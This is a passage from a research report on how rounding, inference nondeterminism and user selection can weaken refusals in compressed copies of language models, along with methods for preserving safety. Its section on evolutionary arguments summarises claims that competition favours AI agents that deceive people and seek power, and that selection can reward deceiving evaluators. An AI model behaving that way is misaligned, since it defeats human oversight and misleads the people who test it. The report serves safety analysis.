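Adding random noise to a model's weights is an imperfect way to simulate quantization. At Hintze's highest mutation rate, about one weight changed per copy, and the change could be large. Rounding to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, but each by no more than half a step. Rounding is also repeatable, unlike random noise.

If each of 100 generations of copies adds fresh noise of the same size, the total error will typically be about ten times as large as after one generation. But rounding 100 times on the same grid gives exactly the same result as rounding once.

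Even for a single generation, noise of the right size can push behaviour the wrong way. Masud and Shefa took their two panda-loving students and compared two 4-bit methods, HQQ and NF4, with other changes of about the same size:

| Change to the weights | Probability of "panda" in the two students (%) |
|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 53.1 and 55.8 |
| HQQ | 65.2 and 71.6 |
| HQQ, with the output layer left at 16 bits | 60.9 and 66.9 |
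| NF4, with the output layer left at 16 bits | 27.9 and 29.5 |
| HQQ's errors with their signs reversed | 44.0 and 46.5 |
| HQQ's errors shuffled, highest of four shuffles | 70.2 and 76.8 |
| HQQ's errors shuffled, lowest of four shuffles | 25.9 and 25.1 |

Random noise matched to HQQ's errors lowered the probability by 1 to 22 points in all three trials, while HQQ raised it by 12 to 16. NF4 roughly halved the preference, although its errors were within 4% of the size of HQQ's. In Kaya's tests of refusals, the effect also depended on the particular pattern of errors.

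The panda results come from one model and one harmless preference, and not every trait is so fragile. The preference was much steadier in students trained on text that openly praised pandas, and it hardly changed under NF4. Masud and Shefa point out that these students' weights had also changed less during training, which could explain the difference.

Noise still has a use as a comparison, because it shows how much damage an error of a given size tends to do.

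### Can errors build up over generations?

Rounding repeatedly on one grid adds no further error, and converting back and forth between two grids may add very little. The four example weights, once rounded to steps of 0.1, are 0.70, −0.20, 0.00 and −0.60. Converting them to a grid with steps of 0.0875 gives 0.70, −0.175, 0.00 and −0.6125, and converting them back gives 0.70, −0.20, 0.00 and −0.60. The finer grid moves each weight by at most half of its step, which isn't enough to change the weight's level on the coarser grid. The weights return to their earlier values as long as the scales stay the same, as they do here because both grids store 0.70 exactly.

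Converting a file through several formats in turn can do more harm. If the values are rounded to five different grids with steps of similar size, and the errors are unrelated, the typical error will be √5, or about 2.2, times that of a single rounding. Few people would do this on purpose, but some conversions happen without anyone intending to compress the model. Li and colleagues list several events that can make software recalculate the 4-bit values in a fine-tuned file, including exporting it with a different tool and upgrading the serving program. No two NVFP4 quantization programs they compared gave bit-identical results. Among programs that all round to the nearest level, the differences lowered accuracy by about one point on the task they measured. Later copies inherit the recalculated values only if somebody saves them.

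Further training can build on earlier errors because it starts from the weights the last round left. It can also repair errors, at least those that hurt the task the developer is training for, but nothing corrects errors that affect only other behaviour. Another of Hintze's experiments is roughly analogous. A line of small models passed down 100 facts in the text each generation learned from, and selection rewarded only accurate, efficient copying. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained copying errors, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions. Refusals could gradually weaken in the same way if each successive developer tested only the new skill.

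Some lines are long enough for that, as Laufer and colleagues found families nearly 40 generations deep. But since models are so rarely derived from quantized versions, these long lines must consist almost entirely of other changes, mainly fine-tuning. The deliberate changes at each step probably matter far more than any rounding error.

For now, most unintended errors from quantization seem to stay in the quantized file and not pass to later copies. This could change as more people fine-tune 4-bit models. A model built from Kimi K2 Thinking wouldn't inherit an unintended quantization error, because Kimi's 4-bit weights are the original. It is riskier to start from a 4-bit file that someone made from a finished 16-bit model, such as the version of Llama that Li and colleagues fine-tuned. If one person fine-tunes such a file, another converts the result to a new format and a third builds on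 that, each step can add to the earlier changes. Nobody appears to have measured refusals at every step of such a sequence.

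## How strongly selection could act on the differences

When a quantized file spreads faster than others, its rounding errors spread with it. How much this changes the behaviour of the copies in use depends on how fast the file spreads, how different it is, and how long this continues. Biologists have simple equations for this that also work for files.

### The Price equation

The Price equation gives the change in the average of any trait from one round of copying to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that can be written as:

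change in average z = Cov(f / f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here z is a copy's trait, such as its refusal rate, and f is its fitness. f̄ is the average fitness of all the copies, and z′ is the average trait among the further copies people make from this one. The second average weights each copy by its fitness.

The first term is a covariance, which measures whether copies that spread faster also tend to have more of the trait. If the faster-spreading copies refuse less, the covariance is negative and the average refusal rate falls, whatever the reason they spread faster. For example, if people choose files only because they are small, and the small files happen to refuse less, the average refusal rate still falls.

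The second term covers changes that happen during copying. It is zero for ordinary downloads, which are exact. If people converted one new copy in ten to another format, and each conversion lowered the refusal rate by two percentage points, this term would be −0.2 points per round, even if no copy spread faster than any other.

### From 1% of use to 50%

With only two copies, the arithmetic is easy. Let p be the share of use that goes to a compressed copy, and let its use grow by a factor of 1 + s for every factor of 1 by which the original's grows. The next round's share is

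p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps)

The denominator is the total, p(1 + s) + (1 − p), which simplifies to 1 + ps. Each round multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by 1 + s. For p to go from 1% to 50%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1 + s) rounds. That is about 94 rounds at a 5% advantage and about 11 at a 50% advantage.

Suppose the compressed copy refuses 12.27 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, as Kadadekar found for two compressed models with 7 billion weights. If the copy's share of use rises from 1% to 50%, the average refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 12.27 × 0.49, or about 6 percentage points, even though nobody selected against refusal.

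| Rounds | Share at a 5% advantage | Fall in average refusals (points) | Share at a 50% advantage | Fall in average refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 6 | 1.3% | 0.04 | 10.3% | 1.1 |
| 12 | 1.8% | 0.1 | 56.7% | 6.8 |
| 24 | 3.2% | 0.3 | 99.4% | 12.1 |
| 94 | 49.8% | 6.0 | almost 100% | 12.1 |

Both advantages are illustrative assumptions, and so is the length of a round. If people reconsider which file to use about once a month, 94 rounds take nearly eight years, far longer than most models stay popular. When Longpre and colleagues measured popularity on Hugging Face, they counted downloads only in a model's first year, partly because a better or more efficient version usually appears within that time. In a year of 12 monthly rounds, a 5% advantage lowers average refusals by only a tenth of a point, while a 50% advantage lowers them by nearly 7 points.

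A copy that starts out rarer takes even longer to spread. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, call this delay the seed penalty. In the two-copy example, starting with a tenth of the original share adds about 47 rounds at a 5% advantage and about 6 at 50%. Selection can't introduce a copy that nobody has made.

An advantage that varies also helps less than its average suggests. Suppose a file's odds relative to its rival rise by 50% in one round and fall by 40% in the next, perhaps because a new chip favours another format. The average change is a 5% gain, but after both rounds the odds are 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they were.

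### What the download figures imply

Download records give a rough idea of how large a real advantage can be. In Longpre and colleagues' data, quantized models' share of popular downloads rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in the first eight months of 2025. The odds that a popular download was a quantized model grew about 3.5-fold from 2023 to 2024, and again from 2024 to 2025. This corresponds to an advantage of 11–13% a month, measured between the midpoints of these periods.

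This figure describes quantized files as a group and doesn't apply to any one file. It also combines several causes. The average downloaded model grew from 0.8 billion weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, so more people needed compression, and suppliers were offering more compressed files. Downloads also measure use imperfectly, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a whole company.

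The records stop in August 2025. If the odds kept rising at that rate afterward, quantized files would account for about half of these downloads by late 2026, but such fast growth often slows.

### When chance outweighs a small advantage

The share rule assumes so many independent choices that luck averages out. With few choices, a copy's share can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call drift. Suppose N people choose a copy in each round. They choose independently and at random, in proportion to each copy's current share, except that the favoured copy gets an extra weight of 1 + s. A standard approximation in population genetics gives the chance that the favoured copy eventually takes over:

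(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A copy with a 5% advantage that starts with 5% of use has a 99% chance of taking over when there are 1,000 independent choosers, a 39% chance with 100, and an 11% chance with 20. A copy with no advantage would have a 5% chance in every case, so with 20 choosers the advantage adds only 6 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, drift dominates when the number of choosers times the advantage (N × s) is well below 1, and selection dominates when it is well above 1.

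Drift can matter even for a model with millions of users, because N counts independent decisions, and many users take whatever file an app or a well-known supplier offers. If a million people download a file in the format a supplier picked, that is closer to one decision than to a million. Longpre and colleagues found that one repackaging group, lmstudio-community, received 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old. Two 4-bit files, made from small Llama and Qwen models, were among the ten most downloaded of these models.

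Drift has no preferred direction, but it can still have large effects. Suppose, again for illustration, that the refusal rates of a model's compressed files differ from the original's by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. If 20 such files share the use equally, their average refusal rate typically differs from the original's by only about 1.3 points. If one file gets all the use, the typical difference is 6 points, and the file's popularity doesn't indicate whether it refuses more or less often than the original.

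### Who selects, and on what

People with laptops often choose a version mainly by whether it fits in memory. On a machine with 8 GiB, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B fits as a Q4_K_M file but not at 16 bits. The compressed file's advantage with this user is far greater than 50%, because the user can't run the original. Users who can run several versions may choose by speed, benchmark scores or number of downloads. Choosing by downloads favours files that are already popular, so an early lead can grow even if the file is no better than the alternatives.

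A program may choose between hosted copies of a model, as the routing service AI Ping does. In May 2026, Li and colleagues published results from the service for the last three months of 2025. About 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan with routing, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the developer's official price. For about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, text generation was about 90% faster on average with routing than through the official service.

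The study notes that it did not test whether the providers' answers were equivalent. The reported saving also excludes the cost of retries and of answers that failed or were cut short. A buyer therefore can't tell from these figures whether the cheaper service was as good or refused as many harmful requests.

Users of AI Ping seem to care more about speed than price, since 77.1% of the default routing set-ups put performance first, though prices for popular models differed little. Some differences rule a provider out altogether. For example, an application built for Anthropic's interface can't use a provider that supports only OpenAI's. In Li and colleagues' tests of 18 providers, an average of 3.6 supported the Anthropic interface for a given model.

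None of these criteria concerns safety, but some may favour compressed copies, because fewer bits make a model cheaper and often faster to run. In Mei, Tian and colleagues' survey, eight of 36 endpoints used 4-bit weights. Routing could therefore plausibly move requests towards more heavily compressed copies, although the AI Ping data don't show this. A router can change its choice with each request, so a round of selection might last seconds instead of a month.

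### How a quality check lets a less cautious copy through

Suppose an engineer accepts any compressed copy whose quality score falls by no more than two points, and runs safety tests only on copies with suspicious quality scores. The nine copies that Kadadekar calls hidden dangers would pass this check. It gives them no advantage over copies that kept their refusals, but it doesn't separate the two groups either, so the engineer would choose between them on price or speed.

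Choosing the copy with the highest quality score can be worse for caution than only requiring a minimum score. Three of the nine copies came from Llama 3.2 1B, and the one with the highest quality score was the least cautious of the three. One possible reason is that a model that declines less also declines fewer harmless tasks, which would raise its quality score.

This pattern doesn't hold in general, since quality and safety rose together in some of Kadadekar's models. Pooling the models can hide such differences, because the pooled correlation may differ from the correlation within each model, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. An engineer who saw good quality scores go with good safety scores in one model could be wrong to expect the same in the next.

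In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when people repeatedly select models by an imperfect test. Each model held a set of "beliefs", and each belief had one number for how well it scored on the test and another for how much good or harm it did. Models with higher test scores were more likely to be copied into the next generation. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

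When test score and real value were unrelated, the models' average value ended close to zero, roughly where it began, as the Price equation predicts when the covariance is zero. But harmful beliefs that scored well on the test grew from an expected 25% of all beliefs to about 35%, because selection removed low-scoring beliefs, both good and bad. When test score and value matched perfectly, these harmful beliefs disappeared. Stricter selection mostly sped up the process and had little effect on the outcome.

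The simulation contains no real language models, so its percentages can't be applied to compressed files, but its logic can. A stricter quality check won't protect refusals if it doesn't measure them. Noise in benchmark scores also weakens selection for quality.

### How large the accidental differences are

Selection can change average behaviour faster when the copies differ more. Accidental differences between copies of one model therefore need comparing with the differences people create on purpose or get by choosing another model. The available measurements come from different tests, so this table gives only a rough idea:

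| What differs | What the test measured | Size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among five models | Refusals of requests that violate medical ethics | 65 |
| Choice among small models | Refusals of harmless requests | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals deliberately removed | Safe answers | 30 |
| Prompting and sampling settings, Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 25 |
| Rounding small models to 4 bits | Refusals of harmless requests | Up to 22 |
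| Worst AWQ file in Kadadekar's study | Refusals, according to an AI judge | 57 |
| Worst Q4_K_M file in Kadadekar's study | Refusals, according to an AI judge | 3 |

Choosing a different model usually changes refusals more than compressing the same one does. The exceptions are the worst compressed files, which come from small models. The table leaves out ordinary fine-tuning, which Kishino and colleagues compared with rounding, but only by the probabilities that models assign to texts.

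*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The original models refused between 2.0% and 45.6% of them. Rounding to 4 bits significantly changed the refusal rates of four models. The rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama 3.2 1B, but fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. The average across all the models barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%.

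Whether selection on cost lowers refusals overall depends on whether quantization shifts refusals in the same direction across models. If people switch to 4-bit copies of many models, and some copies refuse more while others refuse less, the shifts largely cancel out. The covariance in the Price equation is then close to zero, however strongly people prefer cheap copies. The effect on users of any one model can still be large, because they get that model's shift. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ results are the main evidence for a consistent fall in refusals of harmful requests, but Kaya found no such consistency in other AWQ and GPTQ files.

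Selection could also act on refusals directly. Users may prefer a copy that refuses fewer harmless requests, and if it also refuses fewer harmful ones, their choices would favour a less cautious copy. A company worried about its reputation might prefer a more cautious one. These studies measure neither preference.

### Does it matter who does the selecting?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that selection will shape AI systems. Hendrycks argues that these systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, resemble the systems they are based on, and spread at different rates. They need not reproduce, as long as each version resembles the one before. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AI agents that deceive people and seek power, because agents with fewer constraints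 have more ways to succeed.

Hendrycks's argument is partly historical. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The deep-learning systems that replaced programs like it perform better but are much harder to understand, and he sees this as competition reducing safety. He also points out that a product may spread merely because it appears useful.

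Hendrycks is mainly concerned with future agents that have different goals and planning abilities. Extending the argument to rounding errors is an inference, and only part of the argument applies. Compressed files meet the three conditions, and competition on cost favours them. A file that passes a quality check but refuses less often is also a mild case of a product that looks better than it is. But Hendrycks expects rapid change because AI systems could go through many generations in a short time, and most quantized files have no descendants.

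In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that this is little help in predicting which traits will spread. They treat evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees, depending on factors such as how accurate the copying is, where new variation comes from and, most importantly in their view, whether anyone with foresight does the selecting. Dogs also evolved under selection, but breeders often chose gentle, obedient animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that even if variation is random, intelligent selectors crucially change which traits spread.

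They add that market competition doesn't always reduce safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safe flights, regulators demand them, and a crash can ruin an airline.

This reply counts against the idea that rounding errors will lead to selfish or power-seeking AI. It is less reassuring about refusals, because foresight helps only with traits that the selector checks. Passengers hear about plane crashes, but someone who downloads a compressed model usually doesn't know how often it refuses harmful requests. Boudry and Friederich mention that plant breeders sometimes accidentally produced poisonous crops, including potatoes, because they didn't understand the genes they were selecting. Choosing a file for its size and getting a lower refusal rate with it is a similar accident, though this comparison is an inference from their argument, which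 is about selfishness and dominance.

They also ask whether mutations in AI will come from copying errors or from designers. Quantization falls in between, since a person deliberately compresses the model but doesn't choose how the rounding changes its behaviour. Exact downloads of the compressed file resemble one of their marginal cases of Darwinian evolution, in which variants spread at different rates but no new ones arise. They say most computer viruses evolve only in this limited sense.

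Harris's paper is about AI systems that design their own successors. Biological mutations are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, but a designed successor may have little in common with its parent. Harris therefore models AI evolution as a one-way path through a branching tree of possible programs, with people deciding which programs get computing power. Average fitness need not rise in this model, but it approaches the highest level within reach if fitness has an upper limit and at least some minimum share of every program's successors are exact copies that only ever copy themselves.

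If one redesign can change a model that much, small accidental differences should usually matter little by comparison. This is an inference, because Harris doesn't derive it for rounding errors. It fits the table above, where differences between models are mostly larger than those between compressed copies. A new model may also come with new safety training, which can strengthen or weaken refusals far more than a typical Q4_K_M file does.

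Another of Harris's results, which applies more directly to how people choose, is that selection increases both an AI's real ability and its skill at deceiving evaluators if its fitness is the sum of the two. Harris suggests basing selection on objective tests instead of human judgement. That would remove the reward for fooling people, but an objective test of quality would not detect a fall in refusals unless it also measured them.

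### Why selection on a fixed menu stops

Selection uses up the variation it depends on. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, and copying is exact, the equation becomes:

change in average fitness = Var(f) / f̄

This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. The variance is never negative, so average fitness rises until everyone uses the fittest copy that was available at the start. With only one copy left, the variance is zero and average fitness stops changing.

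In the two-copy example with a 5% advantage, the compressed copy's share of use grows by about 1.2 percentage points per round when that share is 50%, but by only 0.05 points when it is 99%. However long the process continues, the average refusal rate can't fall by more than about 12.1 points, because no available copy refuses less than the compressed one. Hintze's self-copying models stopped evolving for the same reason once exact copying had taken over.

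Selection can start again when new files are made. A supplier might make ten compressed versions with different calibration texts and publish the one with the best quality score. The best score of ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. Suppose, for illustration, that refusal rates among the versions have a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of −0.3 with quality. The published version's refusal rate would then be about 2.8 points below average if the supplier tried ten versions and 4.5 points below if it tried a hundred, so trying ten times as many would lower the rate by less than two more points. If the correlation were zero, trying more versions would not change the refusal rate on average.

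Lo and Zhao reach a related result for AI agents that generate and test variants of themselves. When the test rewards the wrong behaviour, trying more variants makes the agents reach that behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. In their model, natural selection can eventually correct the population if real outcomes determine which agents multiply, but this may be slow. This correction does not happen when a supplier never hears that a model failed to refuse a request.

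Each new model release also changes which copies are available, because people compress the new weights from scratch. The rounding errors in the old files disappear along with the old model, although this can take a while. Li and colleagues found that people kept using Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out.

A compression recipe can outlast any one model because suppliers reuse the same formats, settings and calibration texts for each release and copy recipes from one another. If a recipe lowered refusals in nearly every model, suppliers who kept selecting it for its low cost could also keep refusals down from one release to the next. If it raises refusals in one model and lowers them in another, as 4-bit rounding did in the tests with harmless requests, the shifts won't accumulate over successive releases.

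Selection might favour models that withstand compression. Harris describes "survival of the flattest", in which a moderately fit type outlasts a fitter one because mutations harm it less. By analogy, a model that works well in every common format could spread further than a slightly better one that works well only at 16 bits. Developers would then have a reason to make their models robust to rounding. But people who choose by quality alone would favour a model whose quality survived rounding, whether or not its refusals were equally robust.

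## Ways to keep copies alike and what they cost

Each source of difference needs its own control, because a fix for one usually does nothing about the others:

| Source of difference | Control | What the control leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding or pruning in a stored file | An official compressed file, tested by the developer | Files that other people make from the same release |
| Other requests in the batch | Routines that always add in the same order, or a check that replays the tokens | Differences between GPU types, and any fault in the weights or settings |
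| Type of GPU | Arithmetic that gives the same bits on every chip | Any part of the model that still uses the chip's own routines |
| Templates, hidden prompts and sampling settings | Published settings, plus a test suite like Moonshot's for outside providers | Changes that a provider makes after the test |
| Hardware faults | Error-correcting memory, regular chip tests, reloading the weights | Wrong answers between one test and the next |

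### Fixing the order of addition

Batch-invariant routines split each sum the same way at every batch size, so the rounding no longer depends on other people's requests. Thinking Machines Lab had to write them for three operations that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, and normalization, which rescales the activations.

In normalization, each row is summed entirely on one core, even if this leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab uses a single plan for dividing the work, which never splits a sum between cores.

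Attention is harder, because a sum over a long text would take one core too long. Programs normally divide the text evenly into as many parts as they need to keep the cores busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250 or five of 200. The lab instead fixes the length of each part, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. Its program also puts cached and new tokens into one continuous layout before adding, so the boundaries between parts don't depend on how much text the server had already cached.

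The lab measured how much batch-invariant routines slow inference by generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with Qwen3-8B on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with ordinary routines, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention routine. The lab said matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its performance and that it had made little effort to optimize.

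In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss. On an NVIDIA H100, the lab's routine was 63% slower than NVIDIA's standard library at a multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the deterministic mode in SGLang, which LMSYS built on the lab's work. Across eight workloads, it processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second than the ordinary mode. A 36% drop makes a job take 56% longer, close to the lab's own result of 42 seconds against 26.

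In SGLang, one request that needs a repeatable answer slows down its whole batch, because every request in the batch must then use the slower routines. With 11 requests running, the rate fell from 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode to 415 when one of them needed a repeatable answer.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

LLM-42 lets the server generate text in the ordinary way and then checks it:

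1. The server generates a short block of tokens, such as 32, with its usual fast routines.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again, all at once, in a block of fixed size. Most GPU routines add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, so this second pass gives the same result every time.
3. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server sends them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first disagreement, takes the second pass's choice at that point, and generates the rest again.
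4. It replaces the cached values with those from the second pass, so that hidden rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

Checking a block is much faster than generating it because the model processes the whole block in parallel. More than half the requests needed no correction. Longer blocks take less time per token to check, but a disagreement wastes more work. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of tokens with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short blocks from several requests together.

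LLM-42 checks only the requests that users mark as needing repeatable answers. When one request in 11 was marked, the server generated 911 tokens per second, 2% below the ordinary rate. Even with every request marked, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other.

The prototype pauses all requests while it checks, and it can't reuse cached text between requests, which many services rely on to save work. Gond and colleagues measured speed only for Llama 3.1 8B on H100s, though they confirmed that the method gave correct results for several Qwen models on up to four GPUs.

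### Why another type of GPU gives a different answer

Batch-invariant routines and LLM-42 make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but an A100 and an H100 can still produce different results. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trace these differences to how software divides the work and how the chips round numbers.

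Software divides the work to suit the chip. NVIDIA's A100, H100 and L40S have 108, 114 and 142 processing units. For one multiplication, a common rule for keeping these units busy split the same sum into 2 parts on the A100, 16 on the H100 and 8 on the L40S. Some programs instead time several plans on the chip and use the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran such a search on each chip, it picked the same plan on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes.

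The chips also round differently. Matrix multiplication mostly runs on tensor cores, circuits that vary between generations and whose internal rounding NVIDIA doesn't document. In all nine test multiplications on tensor cores, the A100 and L40S produced the same result, which differed from the H100's.

With greedy decoding in BF16, these differences caused between 31% and 100% of test problems to get different answers on at least one pair of the three GPUs, depending on the model and the test.

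To make disagreements rarer, Yuan and colleagues proposed LayerCast, which stores most weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% of problems differed in any of Cooper and colleagues' tests. It can't guarantee zero because of how often models face near-ties.

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million positions. For small x, the share of positions with a gap below x was about 0.1x, though the factor ranged from 0.06 to 0.17 across models. Only about half of shifts raise the runner-up relative to the top token, so a shift of size x changes the top token at roughly 0.05x of positions.

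In BF16, the median shift between GPU types was 0.063, which implies flips in about 0.3% of tokens. If flips are independent, a 1,000-token answer has about a 96% chance of containing at least one. With LayerCast, the median shift between an A100 and an L40S was 0.000018, which lowers that chance to about 0.1%. Ten times more precision makes flips ten times rarer, but only identical results eliminate them.

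Cooper and colleagues' method, ReproFuse, makes the matrix multiplications identical across chips. It avoids tensor cores and uses the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add circuits, which follow a published standard to the last bit. The program splits each sum according to the shape of the matrices alone and always combines the parts in the same order. Seven test multiplications gave the same bits on all three chips.

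The team then compared complete answers from three models with 3 to 8 billion weights on four test sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, every answer was the same on all three GPUs. In the other, the response to one problem was worded differently on the H100, but its final answer was the same.

That one flip came from the attention step, which ReproFuse leaves to each chip's own routines. The gap between the top two logits was bit-identical at 98.4% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% between the H100 and the other GPUs. Matching text on an H100 therefore still depends on the remaining differences being too small to reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

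ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but LayerCast is a slow baseline. Without tensor cores, a typical multiplication took 2.4 times as long when the model was generating text and 5.6 times as long when it was processing a prompt. All the tests used NVIDIA chips with the same software versions, and nobody has yet shown the same agreement between chips from different makers.

| Method | What stays identical | Where | Measured cost |
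|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's routines | Every answer, whatever the batch | One type of GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same job |
| LLM-42 | Answers to marked requests | One type of GPU; speed measured on H100 | 2% fewer tokens per second with one request in 11 marked |
| ReproFuse | Matrix multiplications, and nearly all complete answers | A100, L40S and H100 | Multiplications 2.4 to 5.6 times as long as on tensor cores |

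For most chatbot users, none of these methods is worth a large slowdown, because run-to-run noise has shown no tendency to push behaviour in one direction. Repeatable answers are more valuable to people testing a model or looking for a fault. LLM-42 suits them best because they can request repeatability without imposing it on other customers' requests.

### Keeping safety behaviour through compression

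If a compressed model refuses requests less often than the original, using identical arithmetic does not remove that difference. Several research teams have instead tried changing the compression method or repairing the model after compression.

Q-resafe, from Chen and colleagues, retrains the compressed copy. The original and the copy answer the same prompts, and training treats the original's answer as the better of each pair. The method updates only the weights that matter most for safety, which in the main experiments are the top 60%. It ranks the weights by multiplying each one by how strongly the model's error responds to a change in it.

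The uncompressed Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of harmful prompts. A 4-bit copy repaired with Q-resafe did so for 1.8%, compared with 16.9% to 42.3% for other 4-bit methods. At 2 bits, the rate was at least 36.9% with the other methods and 12.4% with Q-resafe. On Gemma 7B, the rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than before compression.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the retraining rather than from choosing which weights to update. Standard preference training, which skips that selection, reduced harmful answers from two 4-bit copies to 1.5% and 2.4%, about the same as Q-resafe. But it took 9.6 and 3.8 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 for Q-resafe. When Q-resafe updated only the top 20% of weights, 13.9% of answers were still harmful.

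Critical weight protection, from Al Hakim and colleagues, needs no retraining. It measures how sensitive the model's safety and fairness are to each weight, subtracts the weight's importance for general text, and keeps the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits. The team kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits, for an average of 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight. This makes the file only about 30% smaller than the original, compared with 75% for a plain 4-bit file. In English tests on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 20% worked about as well against harmful requests as keeping 60%, and it would lower the average to 6.4 bits.

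The largest gains were in Korean and Arabic, where ordinary AWQ had done the most damage. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

| Model and language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
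| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

The Llama results are hard to explain. Protecting weights should bring a copy closer to its original, but this copy's rate of safe answers to the Korean prompts was 51 percentage points higher than the original's. It matches the original far worse than the ordinary AWQ file does, although someone who wants a safer model may welcome the change.

In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) add a contrastive alignment loss during compression. Most chat models began as a base model, which predicts text but hasn't been trained to refuse. Some compression programs rescale and rotate the weights before rounding, and choose these adjustments so that the compressed model's predictions match the chat model's. The contrastive loss also favors adjustments that move the predictions away from the base model's, but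 only on the 500 tokens where the two models differ most.

They rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits and compared the result with OSTQuant, the method they built on. The scores are percentages of correct answers on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test:

| Model | Original | OSTQuant | With the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
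| Qwen2 7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The method is quick, taking 26 minutes on an A100 for Llama 2 7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant. However, the largest gain is on Llama 3.1 8B, the model the team used to compare settings, and the gain of 0.3 points on Qwen2 could easily be chance. Kharinaev and colleagues also showed that multiple-choice tests are a poor measure of refusals, but Wee and colleagues report that their Qwen2 copy resisted jailbreaks better than the other compressed copies too. The method needs both the base model and the chat model, and some developers publish only one of them.

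In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) address a different problem, using compression to repair safety that a model lost during fine-tuning. For each layer of the original chat model, they train a simple classifier to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless prompts. When they compress the fine-tuned model, they choose the rounding settings to preserve its activations on harmless prompts and to push its activations on harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary.

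The tests of Q-realign used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on data containing between 0% and 20% harmful examples and compressed to 8 bits. The average harmful score was 37.3 without any defence, 12.7 with the best rival method and 7.6 with Q-realign. Accuracy on a general knowledge test was 47.2% with Q-realign, against 47.9% without a defence. Q-realign took under 40 minutes on one consumer GPU. Because the tests started from a fine-tuned model, they don't show how well Q-realign would preserve the refusals of an ordinary copy.

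These methods have had little independent testing. The closest is a comparison by Al Hakim and colleagues, who reimplemented Q-resafe's method of choosing weights but not its retraining. On Llama 3.1 8B with 60% of weights protected, their own method gave harmful answers to 4.3% of prompts in one English test and 7.3% in another, while Q-resafe's selection gave 3.8% and 8.3%, so neither was clearly better. The comparison is also a weak test of repair, because ordinary AWQ hadn't made this model less safe on either test. The results described here for critical weight protection, the contrastive loss and Q-realign all come from the teams that developed those methods, which tested them on models with 13 billion weights or fewer.

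### A release procedure

A developer can't control every copy of an open model but can make it much easier to tell whether a copy matches the tested one. This takes five steps, and a failure at each step produces a different symptom.

1. Publish a signed list of hashes for every file in the release, including the chat template and the tokenizer. If a downloaded file's hash differs from the published one, somebody has changed the file or the download went wrong.

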